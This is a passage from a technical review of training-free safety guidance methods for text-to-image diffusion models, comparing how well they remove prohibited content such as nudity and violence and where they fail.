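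Such a rule makes sense for avoiding particular pictures, such as a photograph the model has memorised, because a small ball excludes little else. A whole class needs a larger ball, and Kim and colleagues used a radius of 300 for Chihuahuas. If colour values run from −1 to 1, as is usual, two 256 by 256 pixel images are 300 apart when their values typically differ by 0.68, about a third of the full range. Many unrelated photographs are probably closer than that, which would explain why almost no other class survived.

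On faces, sparse repellency removed slightly more women than the Safe Denoiser did, but Kim and colleagues report that it frequently produced artefacts. FID worsened from 109 to 131 with sparse repellency and improved to 97 with the Safe Denoiser.

### Safe Text embedding Guidance

None of this steering involves checking what the picture has become. Safe Text embedding Guidance (STG), the method in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, does so by scoring the clean-image estimate. It then changes the prompt's vectors, c, in the direction that makes the estimate safer:

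new c = c + ρ · ∇g

Here g is a safety score for the clean-image estimate, ∇g is the direction in which changing c raises g fastest, and ρ sets the size of the change. For nudity, g is the negative of NudeNet's total confidence in exposed body parts. For violence, g is the negative of the CLIP similarity between the estimate and a text about violence. Like VESFlow, STG scores the average of the possible images when it should average their scores.

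The sampler could push the latent itself in the safer direction, but the result depends heavily on the classifier's scale. The STG paper demonstrates this with a two-dimensional example where the right answer is known. Pushing the data directly worked when the safety score had the correct shape, but failed when the score rose and fell too sharply, even though it still ranked every point correctly. Changing the condition instead was more robust, because what the model had learned about which outputs fit the condition still shaped the result. A theorem in the paper shows that, for small ρ, this change acts like an extra guidance term that favours states where the direction that makes the text safer agrees with the direction that makes it fit the picture better.

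The main tests on newer models used Ring-A-Bell prompts for violence, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the results at the most protective setting. Similarity to the unsteered image is 1 minus LPIPS, where LPIPS measures visual difference.

| Model | Safe images, no safeguard | Safe images, STG | Similarity to the unsteered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 11 percent | 70 percent | 0.60 |
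| Stable Diffusion 3 | 12 percent | 68 percent | 0.57 |
| SDXL | 4 percent | 77 percent | 0.80 |
| LCM, a fast model | 2 percent | 80 percent | 0.48 |

Stronger suppression changed the pictures more. On FLUX, similarity to the unsteered picture fell from 0.85 to 0.70 to 0.60 as the share of safe pictures rose from 28 to 53 to 70 percent. The paper treats high similarity as good, which is reasonable when the unsafe content is incidental. But when the prompt asks for violence, the unsteered picture is violent, so the score doesn't show whether the permitted part of the request survived. A high score might mean the same scene without the blood or a scene that is still mostly violent. Both a good substitute and an irrelevant picture might score low.

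STG needs more memory and time because the sampler has to backpropagate the safety score through the network. Memory use rose from 8 to 45 gigabytes for a batch of four images, and sampling time rose from 16 seconds to between 24 and 51. Half-precision arithmetic cut memory use to 23 gigabytes with little change in safety.

### T2S2

Sakurai, Yan and Xu (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates*, also adjust the prompt's vectors after inspecting the clean-image estimate. Their method, Test-Time Scaling for Safety (T2S2), restarts the picture after each correction, so a correction made late can still affect the early steps.

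The operator supplies a list of prohibited concepts in words, such as "nudity" or "Mickey Mouse". T2S2 decodes the clean-image estimate into pixels and uses CLIP to compute its similarity to each concept. The margin loss is

loss = sum over concepts of max(0, similarity − τ)

with the threshold τ set at 0.19. An estimate with a similarity of 0.25 to "nudity" contributes 0.06, and one with 0.17 contributes nothing. Below the threshold the loss is flat, so T2S2 leaves the prompt alone.

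The restart loop works as follows:

1. The sampler starts from the initial noise and computes the loss at each of the first 10 steps, out of 28.
2. If the loss stays at zero, the loop ends and the current vectors stand.
3. At the first step with a positive loss, the sampler pauses and makes up to K_sub small changes to the prompt's vectors, stopping early if the loss reaches zero.
4. It returns to the same initial noise and tries again with the new vectors, for at most K rounds.

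The changes to the vectors must have low rank, meaning they combine a limited number of patterns (32 by default) across all the tokens. Sakurai and colleagues found that this balanced safety and quality better than unrestricted changes did.

K and K_sub set the compute budget. Both are 3 in the medium setting and 5 in the high setting. On P4D prompts, the median time per image rose from 1.9 seconds with K = 1 and K_sub = 2 to 7.1 seconds with K = 10 and K_sub = 3. On harmless captions it stayed between 1.8 and 1.9 seconds, because the loop seldom had anything to correct.

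The procedure has two gaps. An image that first looks prohibited at step 11 passes unnoticed. After the last round, the sampler uses the adjusted vectors without another run to check whether the adjustment was enough. An operator who wants a guarantee still needs to check the finished picture.

### What T2S2 removed, and what it left

The table shows the share of images in which NudeNet found nudity.

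| Prompts | SD 1.4, no safeguard | Medium | High | SD 3.5, no safeguard | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 9.7 percent | 4.1 | 3.2 | 5.9 percent | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| P4D | 72.8 percent | 19.7 | 5.4 | 44.8 percent | 16.3 | 6.1 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 62.0 percent | 13.9 | 10.1 | 54.4 percent | 13.9 | 6.3 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 48.4 percent | 14.0 | 6.9 | 23.0 percent | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 57.0 percent | 11.9 | 4.9 | 28.1 percent | 12.6 | 4.9 |

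These are large reductions on prompts that ask for nudity, and the larger budget helped in every row. The remaining figures may overstate the problem, because Sakurai and colleagues counted bare feet, bellies and armpits as exposure. On harmless captions, the CLIP score fell only from 25.9 to 25.3 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 26.3 to 26.0 on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

The tests on cartoon characters and artists' styles come closer to comparing central with incidental content. In a prompt such as "Mickey Mouse sits on the chair", the character is the subject, whereas an artist's style is more often a property of a picture that would still make sense without it. Sakurai and colleagues compared T2S2 with a language model that rewrote the prompt.

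| Measure, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | No safeguard | Rewritten prompt | T2S2, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited character recognisable | 83.5 percent | 8.5 percent | 0 |
| CLIP score with the original prompt, characters | 23.9 | 18.1 | 13.1 |
| Prohibited style recognisable | 57.8 percent | 18.6 percent | 9.6 percent |
| CLIP score with the original prompt, styles | 19.4 | 18.4 | 18.1 |

T2S2 removed the characters completely, but the images' CLIP scores, which measure how well they match the prompt, nearly halved. For styles, the scores barely changed. Sakurai and colleagues count a low score as a success here because the prompt names the prohibited character. But an image missing something else in the prompt, such as the chair, would also score low. The results are consistent with T2S2 often removing much of the scene along with the character, although the score can't distinguish between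 the two. Rewriting left a few recognisable characters but apparently kept more of the rest of the scene. T2S2 had little effect on characters it wasn't meant to remove, which remained recognisable in 80 percent of images, down from 84.

### How T2S2 fails

Sakurai and colleagues describe four kinds of failure. Two of them affect prompts that ask for the prohibited concept.

The problem most relevant to central content is "semantic deviation". When the concept is closely tied to the prompt's main subject, the easiest way to lower the loss can be to abandon that subject. The result may be "an abstract texture or an unrelated object" instead of the safe version the user might have expected. This happens because the margin loss is zero for both a clothed person and a grey pattern, so it does not steer the sampler toward the person. T2S2 discourages large changes to the prompt's vectors, but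 nothing in the loss rewards keeping the permitted part of the request.

The opposite failure is under-suppression, where the prohibited content remains. This happens with some indirect or adversarial prompts, and when evidence of the content appears only late in sampling. The allotted corrections may then be too few to bring the loss to zero.

T2S2 can also degrade images from harmless prompts. CLIP doesn't separate concepts cleanly, so a permitted image that shares a texture, style or composition with a prohibited one can exceed the threshold. T2S2 then removes legitimate features along with the suspicious ones, sometimes including an object's identity.

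Finally, image quality can suffer. Each correction satisfies the loss at one step without accounting for the rest of the run. Repeated restarts can push the prompt's vectors into regions the model handles poorly, causing blur, banding, unstable structure or collapsed texture.

A longer list of concepts weakened the suppression of nudity and did more damage to harmless pictures. In the test of multiple concepts, NudeNet flagged 23 percent of P4D images when the list contained only nudity, and 34 percent when it also contained Mickey Mouse, Elsa and Picasso. Adding Picasso did most of the damage to harmless pictures, raising FID from 12.8 to 27.2. Sakurai and colleagues suspect that the region of images acceptable to every term shrinks as the list grows.

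They suggest adding a term that preserves the prompt's meaning, using better image encoders, and spreading the correction over several steps. They give examples of the four failures but no rates, so an operator can't tell from their results how often a request for central content produces a texture.

### Steering towards a named substitute

Kil and colleagues address that weakness by specifying what should replace the prohibited content. Their method, Example-Based Spatial Guidance, uses a pack of paired examples. The pack divides each broad concept into families, each with unsafe phrases, a few example images and safe alternatives. For nudity, one pair is "naked body" and "clothed body". For violence, "blood splatter" is paired with "clean scene", and "mutilated corpse" with "healthy person".

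The sampler starts to intervene when the prompt's direction is similar enough to that of the prohibited concept, and continues for the rest of the run. It uses attention maps to find where each family appears in the picture. In each region, it adds the direction towards the safe phrase and subtracts the direction towards the unsafe one. The example images only help to locate the content. Without them, the average share of acceptable pictures across seven categories of harm fell from 73.6 to 65.0 percent.

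Kil and colleagues scored the results by having a vision-language model label each picture as safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe or not relevant. Safe and partly unsafe pictures both count as acceptable. In a nudity test, "not relevant" means that no person remains in the picture. People agreed with the model's labels 83 percent of the time.

| Method, Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts | Acceptable | Fully unsafe | Not relevant |
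|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 45.6 percent | 50.6 percent | 3.8 percent |
| RECE, a weight-editing method | 54.4 percent | 0 | 45.6 percent |
| SAFREE | 83.5 percent | 11.4 percent | 5.1 percent |
| Example-Based Spatial Guidance | 96.2 percent | 2.5 percent | 1.3 percent |

Judged on full nudity alone, RECE would have ranked first with a perfect score, but nearly half its pictures contained no person. Kil and colleagues also found that NudeNet and Q16 often classify collapsed, meaningless images as safe. Their own method had a low rate of pictures without a person, which is good evidence that a nearby substitute can produce a usable picture even when the request's central content is nudity.

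Other subjects are harder to replace. On the I2P prompts that Q16 rated most toxic, the share of acceptable images rose from 15 to 93 percent for shocking content, but only from 43 to 58 percent for self-harm and from 32 to 47 percent for illegal activity. The method also takes about five times as long as unprotected sampling at 50 steps. Kil and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each concept.

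They don't report how results vary with how much of the frame the prohibited content fills. In principle, the method has an advantage over the region-based UVR when that content fills the frame, because it needs no safe surroundings to copy from. A frame-filling wound would turn into whatever the operator had named, perhaps healthy skin. But the sampler rescales each attention map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, even if the whole picture is prohibited. With the settings for violence, the text-based map gives the lowest-scoring spot only about 5 percent of full strength. Unless the image-based map covers that spot, part of the wound could go uncorrected.

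### A learned controller

The other methods follow fixed rules about when and how strongly to intervene. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, train a small network to make these decisions and keep the image model frozen.

A second small network, the probe, uses the clean-image estimate to score how unsafe the picture is becoming. Han and Lee trained it to imitate NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service, so it needs neither the decoder nor an outside service during sampling. It missed 4 percent of unsafe states in ordinary runs and 6 percent once the controller was steering. At every fifth of the 50 steps, the controller receives this score and a summary of the latent, and chooses a strength, a, between 0 and 1. The controller's training rewarded a falling unsafe score, an attractive final image and a good match with the prompt, and penalised strong interventions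 and large departures from the unsteered run.

The correction is a cautious form of negative guidance. As before, n, p and u are the predictions for no prompt, the user's prompt and the unsafe concept. The correction acts only at positions where p − n and u − n have the same sign, and there it subtracts the smaller of the two, multiplied by a and a fixed factor κ. It therefore targets only what the prompt itself adds in the unsafe direction.

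That restraint protects incidental detail but makes central content harder to remove. When the prompt and the unsafe concept coincide, the correction works like the subtraction formula with weight κ · a, except at positions where the signal is negligible. Han and Lee chose κ so that the correction would not override ordinary guidance, so some guidance towards the prohibited subject should remain. With a guidance scale of 7.5 and κ · a = 5, for example, a third of it is left. Two of the training rewards also discourage removal in this case, because a picture that matches an unsafe prompt or stays close to the unsteered run will usually contain the prohibited content.

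The results are consistent with this limit. On I2P prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the controller reduced the share of inappropriate images from 41 to 21 percent, the same share as with SAFREE. (Han and Lee's ablation tests give 19 percent for the same method.) On adversarial versions of the prompts, the controller did better than SAFREE, with 17 percent against 20. For the worst of 25 ordinary prompts, the expected share of inappropriate images was still 68 percent, down from 95. Han and Lee don't say whether these worst-case prompts ask for prohibited content as their subject, or report results by how much of the picture that content fills.

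## Choosing when to intervene and how hard

Han and Lee's controller learns when to intervene, but most methods follow a schedule that their designers chose in advance, and designers disagree about the timing. SLD delays its intervention to preserve the image's composition. Safety-Guided Flow, a newer method that steers with example images, intervenes from the start of sampling and then stops.

An image's layout and subject form before its details, so the best time to intervene depends on what the safeguard has to remove. It can remove a bloodstain from a soldier's sleeve after the soldier has taken shape, but a wound that fills the frame forms in the first few steps, so a late safeguard has to replace the subject of a partly generated image.

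The direction of early noise predictions also tends to persist. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the predictions at consecutive steps of a 30-step run and found cosine similarities of up to 0.995 during the first 25 steps. Some of that similarity is unavoidable, since both predictions estimate mostly the same noise.

In image editing, by contrast, Yang and colleagues found that an uploaded picture keeps introducing harmful content into the new one through most of the sampling steps, so a safeguard that stops early is probably a poor fit.

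### SLD's warm-up

Schramowski and colleagues recommend a warm-up of 5 to 20 steps, and never more than half the run. They reason that a strong intervention at the start could change the picture drastically before there is much of it to preserve, whereas a later one mostly alters fine detail.

The stronger settings shorten the warm-up and leave fewer flagged images, but they also raise the safety scale and the threshold. None of the experiments varied the warm-up alone, so they don't show how much of the reduction comes from shortening it.

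### Safety-Guided Flow's potential function

Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Safety-Guided Flow*, define a potential function, E, which is low when the clean-image estimate resembles the images in the negation set and higher when it doesn't. The sampler moves the estimate in the direction that raises E fastest. E is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of how much two sets of samples differ. Here one set is the N examples and the other contains only the current estimate, x:

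E(x) = k(x, x) + average of k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2 · average of k(x, yᵢ)

The yᵢ are the examples, and k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²) is a bell-curve similarity of width σ. The first term is always 1 and the second doesn't involve x, so only the third matters. The gradient is

∇E = (2/σ²) · Z · (x − ȳ)

where Z is the average similarity and ȳ is the average of the examples, weighted by similarity. The Safe Denoiser pushes in the same direction, and Kim, Kim and Park prove that the two corrections differ only by a positive factor when their bell curves match.

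With a single prohibited example at distance d, the push is proportional to d · exp(−d²/2σ²). It peaks at d = σ and drops to about 5 percent of the peak at 3σ. It also vanishes as d approaches zero, so an estimate that almost coincides with the example is barely pushed.

The code resets σ at each step so that an example at the typical distance of the estimate's nearest neighbours has a similarity of 0.05, so even a harmless picture far from every example gets some push until the window closes. The function printed in the appendix returns the gradient of the similarity, which points towards the examples, so it is worth checking that an installed copy subtracts it.

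### The argument for a critical window

The theoretical case for early guidance comes from control barriers, a tool for keeping robots out of dangerous regions. Let h(x) be positive for safe states, negative for prohibited ones and zero on the boundary. Kim, Kim and Park make two assumptions about states near the boundary:

- the push raises h at a rate of at least μ per unit of strength;
- the model's own motion changes h at a rate of at most L · |h|, which shrinks to zero at the boundary.

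They then derive a lower bound on h at a chosen deadline. A push of strength β at time u adds this much to the bound:

μ · β · exp(total of L from u to the deadline)

The exponential is larger for earlier pushes. If L is 4 and the deadline comes 40 percent of the way through the run, a push at the start counts about five times (e^1.6) as much as one at the deadline. After the deadline, the sampler can stop pushing, provided the model keeps safe states safe without further pushes.

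The stated assumptions are not enough for the proof, which applies the worst case for the prohibited side of the boundary to both sides. On the prohibited side, the worst case is that the model carries the state deeper, so delay makes the state harder to bring back. On the safe side, the worst case is that the model draws the state back towards the boundary, which undoes more of an early push than a late one. The proof therefore shows that earlier intervention is better only while the state is on the prohibited side, which is arguably where a request for central content spends its first steps.

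The assumptions are also harder to satisfy when the prohibited content is central to the image. Kim, Kim and Park call the second assumption strong, but defend it by saying that a state near the prohibited region is almost finished, so the model no longer moves it much. But if the prompt asks for a gory wound, the model moves the state toward the prohibited region from the start, and classifier-free guidance keeps pulling it that way after the safeguard stops. They acknowledge that one of their test sets, MMA-Diffusion, includes cases where the model's own motion can dominate.

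### Moving the window

Kim, Kim and Park also varied the window in practice, using Safety-Guided Flow alongside SAFREE on three sets of nudity prompts. They ran three experiments:

- They kept the strength per step constant and lengthened the window from the first fifth of the run to nearly all of it.
- They lengthened the window in the same way but lowered the strength, so that the total push stayed the same.
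- They kept the window at about a fifth of the run and moved it later.

The attack success rate was lowest with the earliest windows, which covered the first fifth or two-fifths of the run. It was higher with longer or later windows. The third experiment is the clearest evidence for early action because only the timing changed.

In the first test, more nudity remained with a longer guidance window, which is odd because the longer window includes all of the early guidance. The strength may be part of the reason, because these experiments used 0.03, twenty times the setting in the paper's main nudity tests. In a test on memorised training images, guidance throughout the run suppressed copying slightly better than stopping early. The 95th-percentile similarity to training images fell from 0.437 to 0.317 with full guidance and to 0.328 with the early stop. Stopping early gave better picture quality,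 with an FID of 32.4 against 43.1.

A case study in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) seems to support intervening later instead, since it reports stronger safety effects at "later diffusion timesteps". But it also describes its best configuration as "50 steps", so the comparison may be between longer and shorter runs, which would not show when to intervene.

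### The delay before a negative prompt works

A negative prompt takes effect later than the main prompt. When Ban and colleagues put "glasses" in the main prompt for a picture of a woman, the network's attention for that word settled on her head within four steps, but this took until the eighth step when the word was in the negative prompt. The network processes the two prompts separately from the same noisy state, and their predictions are combined only when the sampler subtracts one from the other, so attention for the negative prompt can't settle on her head until a face appears. Over ten pairs of prompts, the influence of negative nouns peaked at step 5 of 30, and that of negative adjectives levelled off around step 10.

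Negative prompting removed an object in fewer steps when it started later, but it no longer removed the object after step 11. Removal took about ten steps when negative prompting started at the first step and about four when it started at the sixth.

Ban and colleagues therefore recommend applying the negative prompt only in steps 5 to 15, and tested this on captions from six datasets. GPT-4V judged the delayed version closer to the original picture in 83 percent of comparisons. But the delayed version removed the object less often, in 54 percent of cases against 63 percent for a negative prompt at every step. Human judges also found that it removed the object less often, in 65 percent of cases against 80 percent. The caption of the results table swaps the 54 and 63 percent figures, but the ratios printed beside them fit only the order given here.

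Stopping a negative prompt early can add the object it was meant to remove. In one example, using "glasses" as a negative prompt during only the first three steps produced a picture with glasses, though the same run without the negative prompt had none. Ban and colleagues explain that subtracting an object from a plain background leaves an object-shaped pattern, which the model starts to complete and keeps completing if the negative prompt stops at that point. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) uses this effect on purpose to push pictures towards unusual designs. In a safeguard, the effect is a hazard, mainly for harmless prompts that would never have produced the object.

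### Whether the two pieces of advice conflict

| Method | Steers away from | Active steps |
|---|---|---|
| SLD, weak | words | 16 to 50 of 50 |
| SLD, medium | words | 11 to 50 of 50 |
| SLD, strong | words | 8 to 50 of 50 |
| SLD, maximum | words | all 50 |
| Delayed negative prompt | words | 5 to 15 of 30 |
| Safe Denoiser | example images | about 1 to 11 of 50 |
| Safety-Guided Flow, nudity tests | example images | about 1 to 20 of 50 |

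SLD's medium setting has a warm-up that skips almost exactly the steps in which the Safe Denoiser acts. This difference in timing reflects different goals. The warm-up preserves the image's composition, which makes sense when the prohibited content is incidental but not when it is central, because then the composition itself has to change.

The measurements mostly fit this reading. In Ban and colleagues' tests, delaying negative prompting preserved the original picture better, while starting it at the first step removed more objects. On nudity prompts, Safety-Guided Flow did worse with later windows, and Choi and Yoon found that skipping only the first of eight steps doubled VESFlow's attack success rate.

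These results suggest waiting when the prohibited content is incidental and starting at once when it is central, but this rule is still an inference. None of the experiments tested one safeguard at different starting steps on prompts sorted by whether the prohibited content was central or incidental. The delay that Ban and colleagues measured may also be shorter for central content. If the prompt itself describes a wound, a negative prompt about wounds should take effect as soon as the main prompt does.

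The advice to stop intervening early has narrower support. It comes from methods that push away from a blend of stored pictures, and that blend acts as noise once the sampler is working on detail. A push computed from the model's own prediction for a concept doesn't necessarily have this problem. With negative prompts, stopping early risks creating the object they are meant to exclude.

An operator also has to choose a guidance schedule before knowing what kind of request has arrived. Yu and Moon argue for strong guidance early on, but SP-Guard uses its first ten steps as a warm-up to measure the risk. The operator could check the prompt before sampling starts, then skip the warm-up for flagged requests and use a short one for the rest.

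### Too little and too much

The Safe Denoiser corrects a state only if its average similarity to the example images exceeds a threshold. Kim and colleagues varied this threshold and found that intermediate values worked best. With a very high threshold, the method never acts, and the attack success rate is about 60 percent, the same as with SAFREE alone. The rate fell below 50 percent at the best intermediate values and rose again at a threshold of zero, where the method corrects every state.

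The high-threshold end of the curve is easy to understand, but the low-threshold end is surprising, because a state unlike any example gets only a small correction. For such a state, "away from the examples" may be a nearly arbitrary direction, which can lead to prohibited pictures that the negation set doesn't cover. Correcting more states isn't always safer, so an operator has to test to find the threshold at the bottom of the curve.

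Too much strength also degrades images. In Kim, Kim and Park's tests of variety on Stable Diffusion 3, precision was 0.88 without guidance. Applying sparse repellency throughout the run lowered it to 0.79 at a strength of 0.03 and to 0.53 at a strength of 1. Stopping early didn't help at the higher strength, where precision was 0.52, so a short window doesn't make up for excessive strength.

Adapting the strength to each image may avoid intervening too weakly or too strongly. When Han and Lee replaced their controller's choices with a constant strength of 0.5, the expected share of inappropriate images for the worst of 25 prompts rose from 68 to 76 percent, and FID worsened from 15.8 to 17.2. They tested only that constant, so a better one might close some of the gap.

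### Decoupled Safety Control

*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) traces both kinds of error to a common design choice. A typical safeguard uses a single description of what is unsafe, such as SLD's list of terms, to specify what to avoid, detect whether the current image is becoming unsafe, build the correction, and decide how long to apply it. This works when the unsafe part is distinct, but when harmful and permitted meaning are mixed, the same description can't also indicate what to keep.

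The method is an addition to SLD or SAFREE. At each step the existing safeguard acts as usual, and the controller chooses one of three routes for an extra correction:

- **Suppress** applies the correction in full.
- **Balance** first takes out some of the part that would also remove permitted meaning.
- **Release** adds nothing and leaves the existing safeguard's step as it is.

To choose, the controller compares predictions that the safeguard has already computed. With SLD, the difference between the prompt's prediction and the unsafe concept's serves as evidence of harm, and the difference between the prompt's prediction and the no-prompt one serves as evidence of what to keep. Suppress and balance each have to pass three tests:

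- Agreement with what the prompt asks for, on a scale from 0 to 1, must be at least 0.80.
- Overlap between what the route would remove and what it should keep, measured as a cosine, must be at most 0.56.
- The average coverage of the picture or the tokens, where the safeguard provides a map of it, must be at least 0.08.

If both routes pass, the controller chooses the one that the evidence of harm supports more strongly. If neither passes, it releases. On the balance route, it removes a fraction of the shared part equal to the overlap divided by 0.56, so it removes half when the overlap is 0.28.

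Apart from release, the extra correction stays at full strength for the first 72 percent of the run, then fades by at most 85 percent. In a 50-step run, the fade begins after step 36, long after Safety-Guided Flow has stopped.

The ablations used SAFREE on MMA-Diffusion prompts. Each row below returns one stage to SAFREE's default behaviour and keeps the others.

| Version | Attack success rate |
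|---|---|
| SAFREE alone | 60.1 percent |
| Full method | 16.7 percent |
| Without evidence from the current step | 39.4 percent |
| Without the estimates of harm, agreement and overlap | 41.9 percent |
| Without the choice of route | 45.2 percent |
| Without the route-specific correction | 46.2 percent |
| Without control of strength and fading | 49.2 percent |

Removing any one stage eliminates more than half of the improvement. The five losses add up to 138 points, but the full method gains only 43, so the stages evidently depend on one another and the table can't show how much each contributes. The largest loss comes from removing the stage that controls both strength and timing, so it doesn't measure the effect of timing alone.

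### When harmful and permitted meaning cannot be separated

The release rule fails open when the two meanings coincide. In a request for a close-up of a gory wound, the direction to remove and the direction to keep are nearly the same. Their overlap exceeds 0.56, both routes fail, and the controller adds nothing. That leaves plain SLD or SAFREE to handle the kind of prompt on which they are weakest.

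Even at a slightly lower overlap of 0.5, the balance route still removes 89 percent of the part of the correction that opposes the prompt. This keeps the soldiers in a medieval battle, but it also keeps the wound, which should be removed. With SLD, the evidence of harm also shrinks when the prompt describes the concept, as does SLD's own push. Small content can also trigger release, since a banned emblem on a coin might cover less than 8 percent of the picture.

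These are deductions from the published rule, and the one relevant measurement is more encouraging. On MMA-Diffusion prompts, which ask for sexual content, the controller seldom fell back on SAFREE's default, and the attack success rate dropped sharply. Nudity may be a favourable case because SAFREE's filtered prompt can still describe a person, so the controller has something to keep. *Decoupled Safety Control* doesn't report how often each route occurs for subjects without such a substitute.

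An operator can find out by logging the routes. If a classifier flags a prompt as unsafe and the controller still releases at most of the steps, the sensible response is to stop the run. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) describes a safeguard that is built to stop runs. At several early steps, it compares the network's internal activations with and without the prompt, which classifier-free guidance already computes. A linear classifier then ends the runs it flags and leaves the others unchanged.

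## Testing a safeguard on requests for the prohibited thing itself

The usual test sets mix prompts that ask for a prohibited picture with prompts that merely tend to produce one, so published scores are weak evidence of how a safeguard handles direct requests.

### What the common test sets measure

Schramowski and colleagues built I2P from Lexica, a searchable collection of images made by Stable Diffusion users and the prompts behind them. They chose 26 keywords for seven categories (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity) and took the prompts of the top 250 images for each keyword. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts. Lexica's search compares the keyword with the images themselves, so a mildly worded prompt could enter the set because its image looked violent.

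I2P therefore mostly tests safeguards on content that nobody asked for. Perspective, a service that rates the toxicity of text, marked only 1.5 percent of the prompts as toxic, and toxic wording was only weakly related to inappropriate images. Wording is a rough guide to what users wanted, since a request for a gory wound needn't contain an offensive word. I2P also labels prompts "hard" if they yield mainly inappropriate images. An operator can select these prompts, but someone still has to read them to separate direct requests from accidents like the "country body" prompts.

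CoPro covers the same seven categories, and researchers usually score it with Q16. It is mainly useful for checking whether a safeguard tuned for one kind of harm helps with the others. When Kim and colleagues added the Safe Denoiser to SAFREE, the average inappropriate probability fell from 15.3 to 14.4 percent, but it rose from 14.4 to 16.1 percent for illegal activity and from 15.0 to 15.9 percent for shocking content. Without a safeguard, sexual content had the lowest score of the seven categories, at 12 percent. This low score may reflect the classifier more than the pictures, because Q16 was trained on photographs that included little explicit nudity. Schramowski and colleagues added NudeNet to their test for this reason.

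Ring-A-Bell, P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and MMA-Diffusion contain prompts built to defeat safeguards. Their nudity prompts come closer to testing central content, since most of them produce nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4 without a safeguard. But a safeguard can fail on these prompts either because it doesn't detect the request or because it detects the request and can't remove the subject. Only plainly worded requests isolate the second problem, because they are easy to detect.

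### Prompts chosen for a high prohibited share

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Six-CD*, assembled a test set for six kinds of content: harm, nudity, celebrities, copyrighted characters, objects and art styles. For each harm or nudity prompt, they generated five images without a safeguard and measured the fraction that a classifier flagged. This fraction, which they call the prompt's effectiveness, estimates the prohibited share. The full set has 6,326 harm prompts and 4,518 nudity prompts. Subsets of 991 harm prompts and 1,539 nudity prompts include only those that produced the content in at least four of the five images.

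Ren and colleagues recommend the subsets because testing on images that would have been harmless anyway wastes computation. They found that nine removal methods performed consistently on the full sets and the subsets, with correlations of 0.98 for both harm and nudity. A high correlation shows that the methods keep roughly the same order. It doesn't show that each works equally well on both, and some of the steering methods did noticeably worse on the high-share prompts:

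- A negative prompt left 41 percent of the harmful images in place on the full set and 57 percent on the subset.
- SLD left 27 percent of the harmful images on the full set and 38 percent on the subset.
- SEGA left 39 percent of the nude images on the full set and 58 percent on the subset.

The table labels these figures as the shares removed, but they must be the shares that remained, because a method that hardly changed the detection rate scores 98.9 percent. Not every result fits the pattern. SEGA's result for harm stayed at about 23 percent, and SLD's for nudity rose only from 15 to 16 percent, although the paper's detection rates imply that the subset figure should be about 51 percent. The results for ESD, a weight-editing method, changed little, from 64 to 67 percent for harm and from 18 to 16 percent for nudity. Overall, this is fairly direct evidence, though from only one model, that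 steering by name can remove a smaller fraction of prohibited images when the share of prohibited images is high.

But a high share is only part of the difficulty. The next table gives detection rates on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the high-share subsets for harm and nudity.

| Safeguard | Harm | Nudity | Celebrities | Characters | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 percent | 81 percent | 94 percent | 97 percent | 93 percent |
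| Negative prompt | 45 percent | 21 percent | 24 percent | 18 percent | 45 percent |
| SLD | 31 percent | 42 percent | 0.4 percent | 8 percent | 9 percent |
| SEGA | 17 percent | 54 percent | 87 percent | 93 percent | 89 percent |
| ESD | 51 percent | 12 percent | 2 percent | 0.6 percent | 8 percent |

The prompts for celebrities and characters name them outright, usually as the subject, and SLD still removed nearly all of them. Steering can evidently suppress central content when one name describes it completely. No single name covers "harm", and Ren and colleagues suspect that it is harder to remove because those prompts are varied and indirect. SLD also becomes less effective when it has many things to remove. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it left 8 percent of characters recognisable when it had one to remove and 75 percent when it had 100, because a list that long doesn't fit in the text encoder.

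### Measuring what survives removal

Ren and colleagues also write prompts in pairs. One prompt includes the prohibited concept and the other omits only that concept, so "Mickey Mouse is eating a burger" might be paired with "eating a burger". They generate an image from the first prompt with the safeguard on, then compute the image's CLIP similarity to the second. This *in-prompt CLIP score* measures prompt fidelity more directly than the usual score, which compares the image with the whole prompt.

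Fifteen people compared 50 pairs of images to check the measure. They agreed with it 87 percent of the time, and 95 percent of the time when the two scores differed by more than 0.03. For every method and every category, the in-prompt score was lower than the score on harmless prompts. In one example, a retraining method removed Iron Man from a scene of him watching fireworks by a lake, and the fireworks disappeared too.

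A low in-prompt score, though, can mean either that the burger has gone or that Mickey Mouse is still there, since the permitted version doesn't mention him. In a test on another model, one weight-editing method left nudity in 89 percent of images, and its in-prompt score was only 0.29, compared with 0.33 on harmless prompts. An operator can make the score easier to interpret by also scoring the unprotected model's pictures and pictures generated from the permitted version. A good safeguard's score should be close to that of the second set.

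### Results on three adversarial sets

The table below shows attack success rates for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4, again with NudeNet's cut-off at 0.6. Ring-A-Bell has 79 prompts here, UnlearnDiffAtk 116 and MMA-Diffusion 1,000. The rows for Safety-Guided Flow and Decoupled Safety Control come from *Decoupled Safety Control*, and the others come from Kim and colleagues.

| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | FID, harmless captions |
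|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7 percent | 80.9 percent | 96.2 percent | 25.0 |
| SLD | 48.1 percent | 62.9 percent | 88.1 percent | 36.5 |
| SLD + Safe Denoiser | 35.4 percent | 52.6 percent | 48.1 percent | 36.6 |
| SLD + Safety-Guided Flow | 22.8 percent | 35.3 percent | 29.7 percent | 36.8 |
| SLD + Decoupled Safety Control | 8.9 percent | 6.0 percent | 16.9 percent | 32.7 |
| SAFREE | 27.8 percent | 35.3 percent | 60.1 percent | 25.3 |
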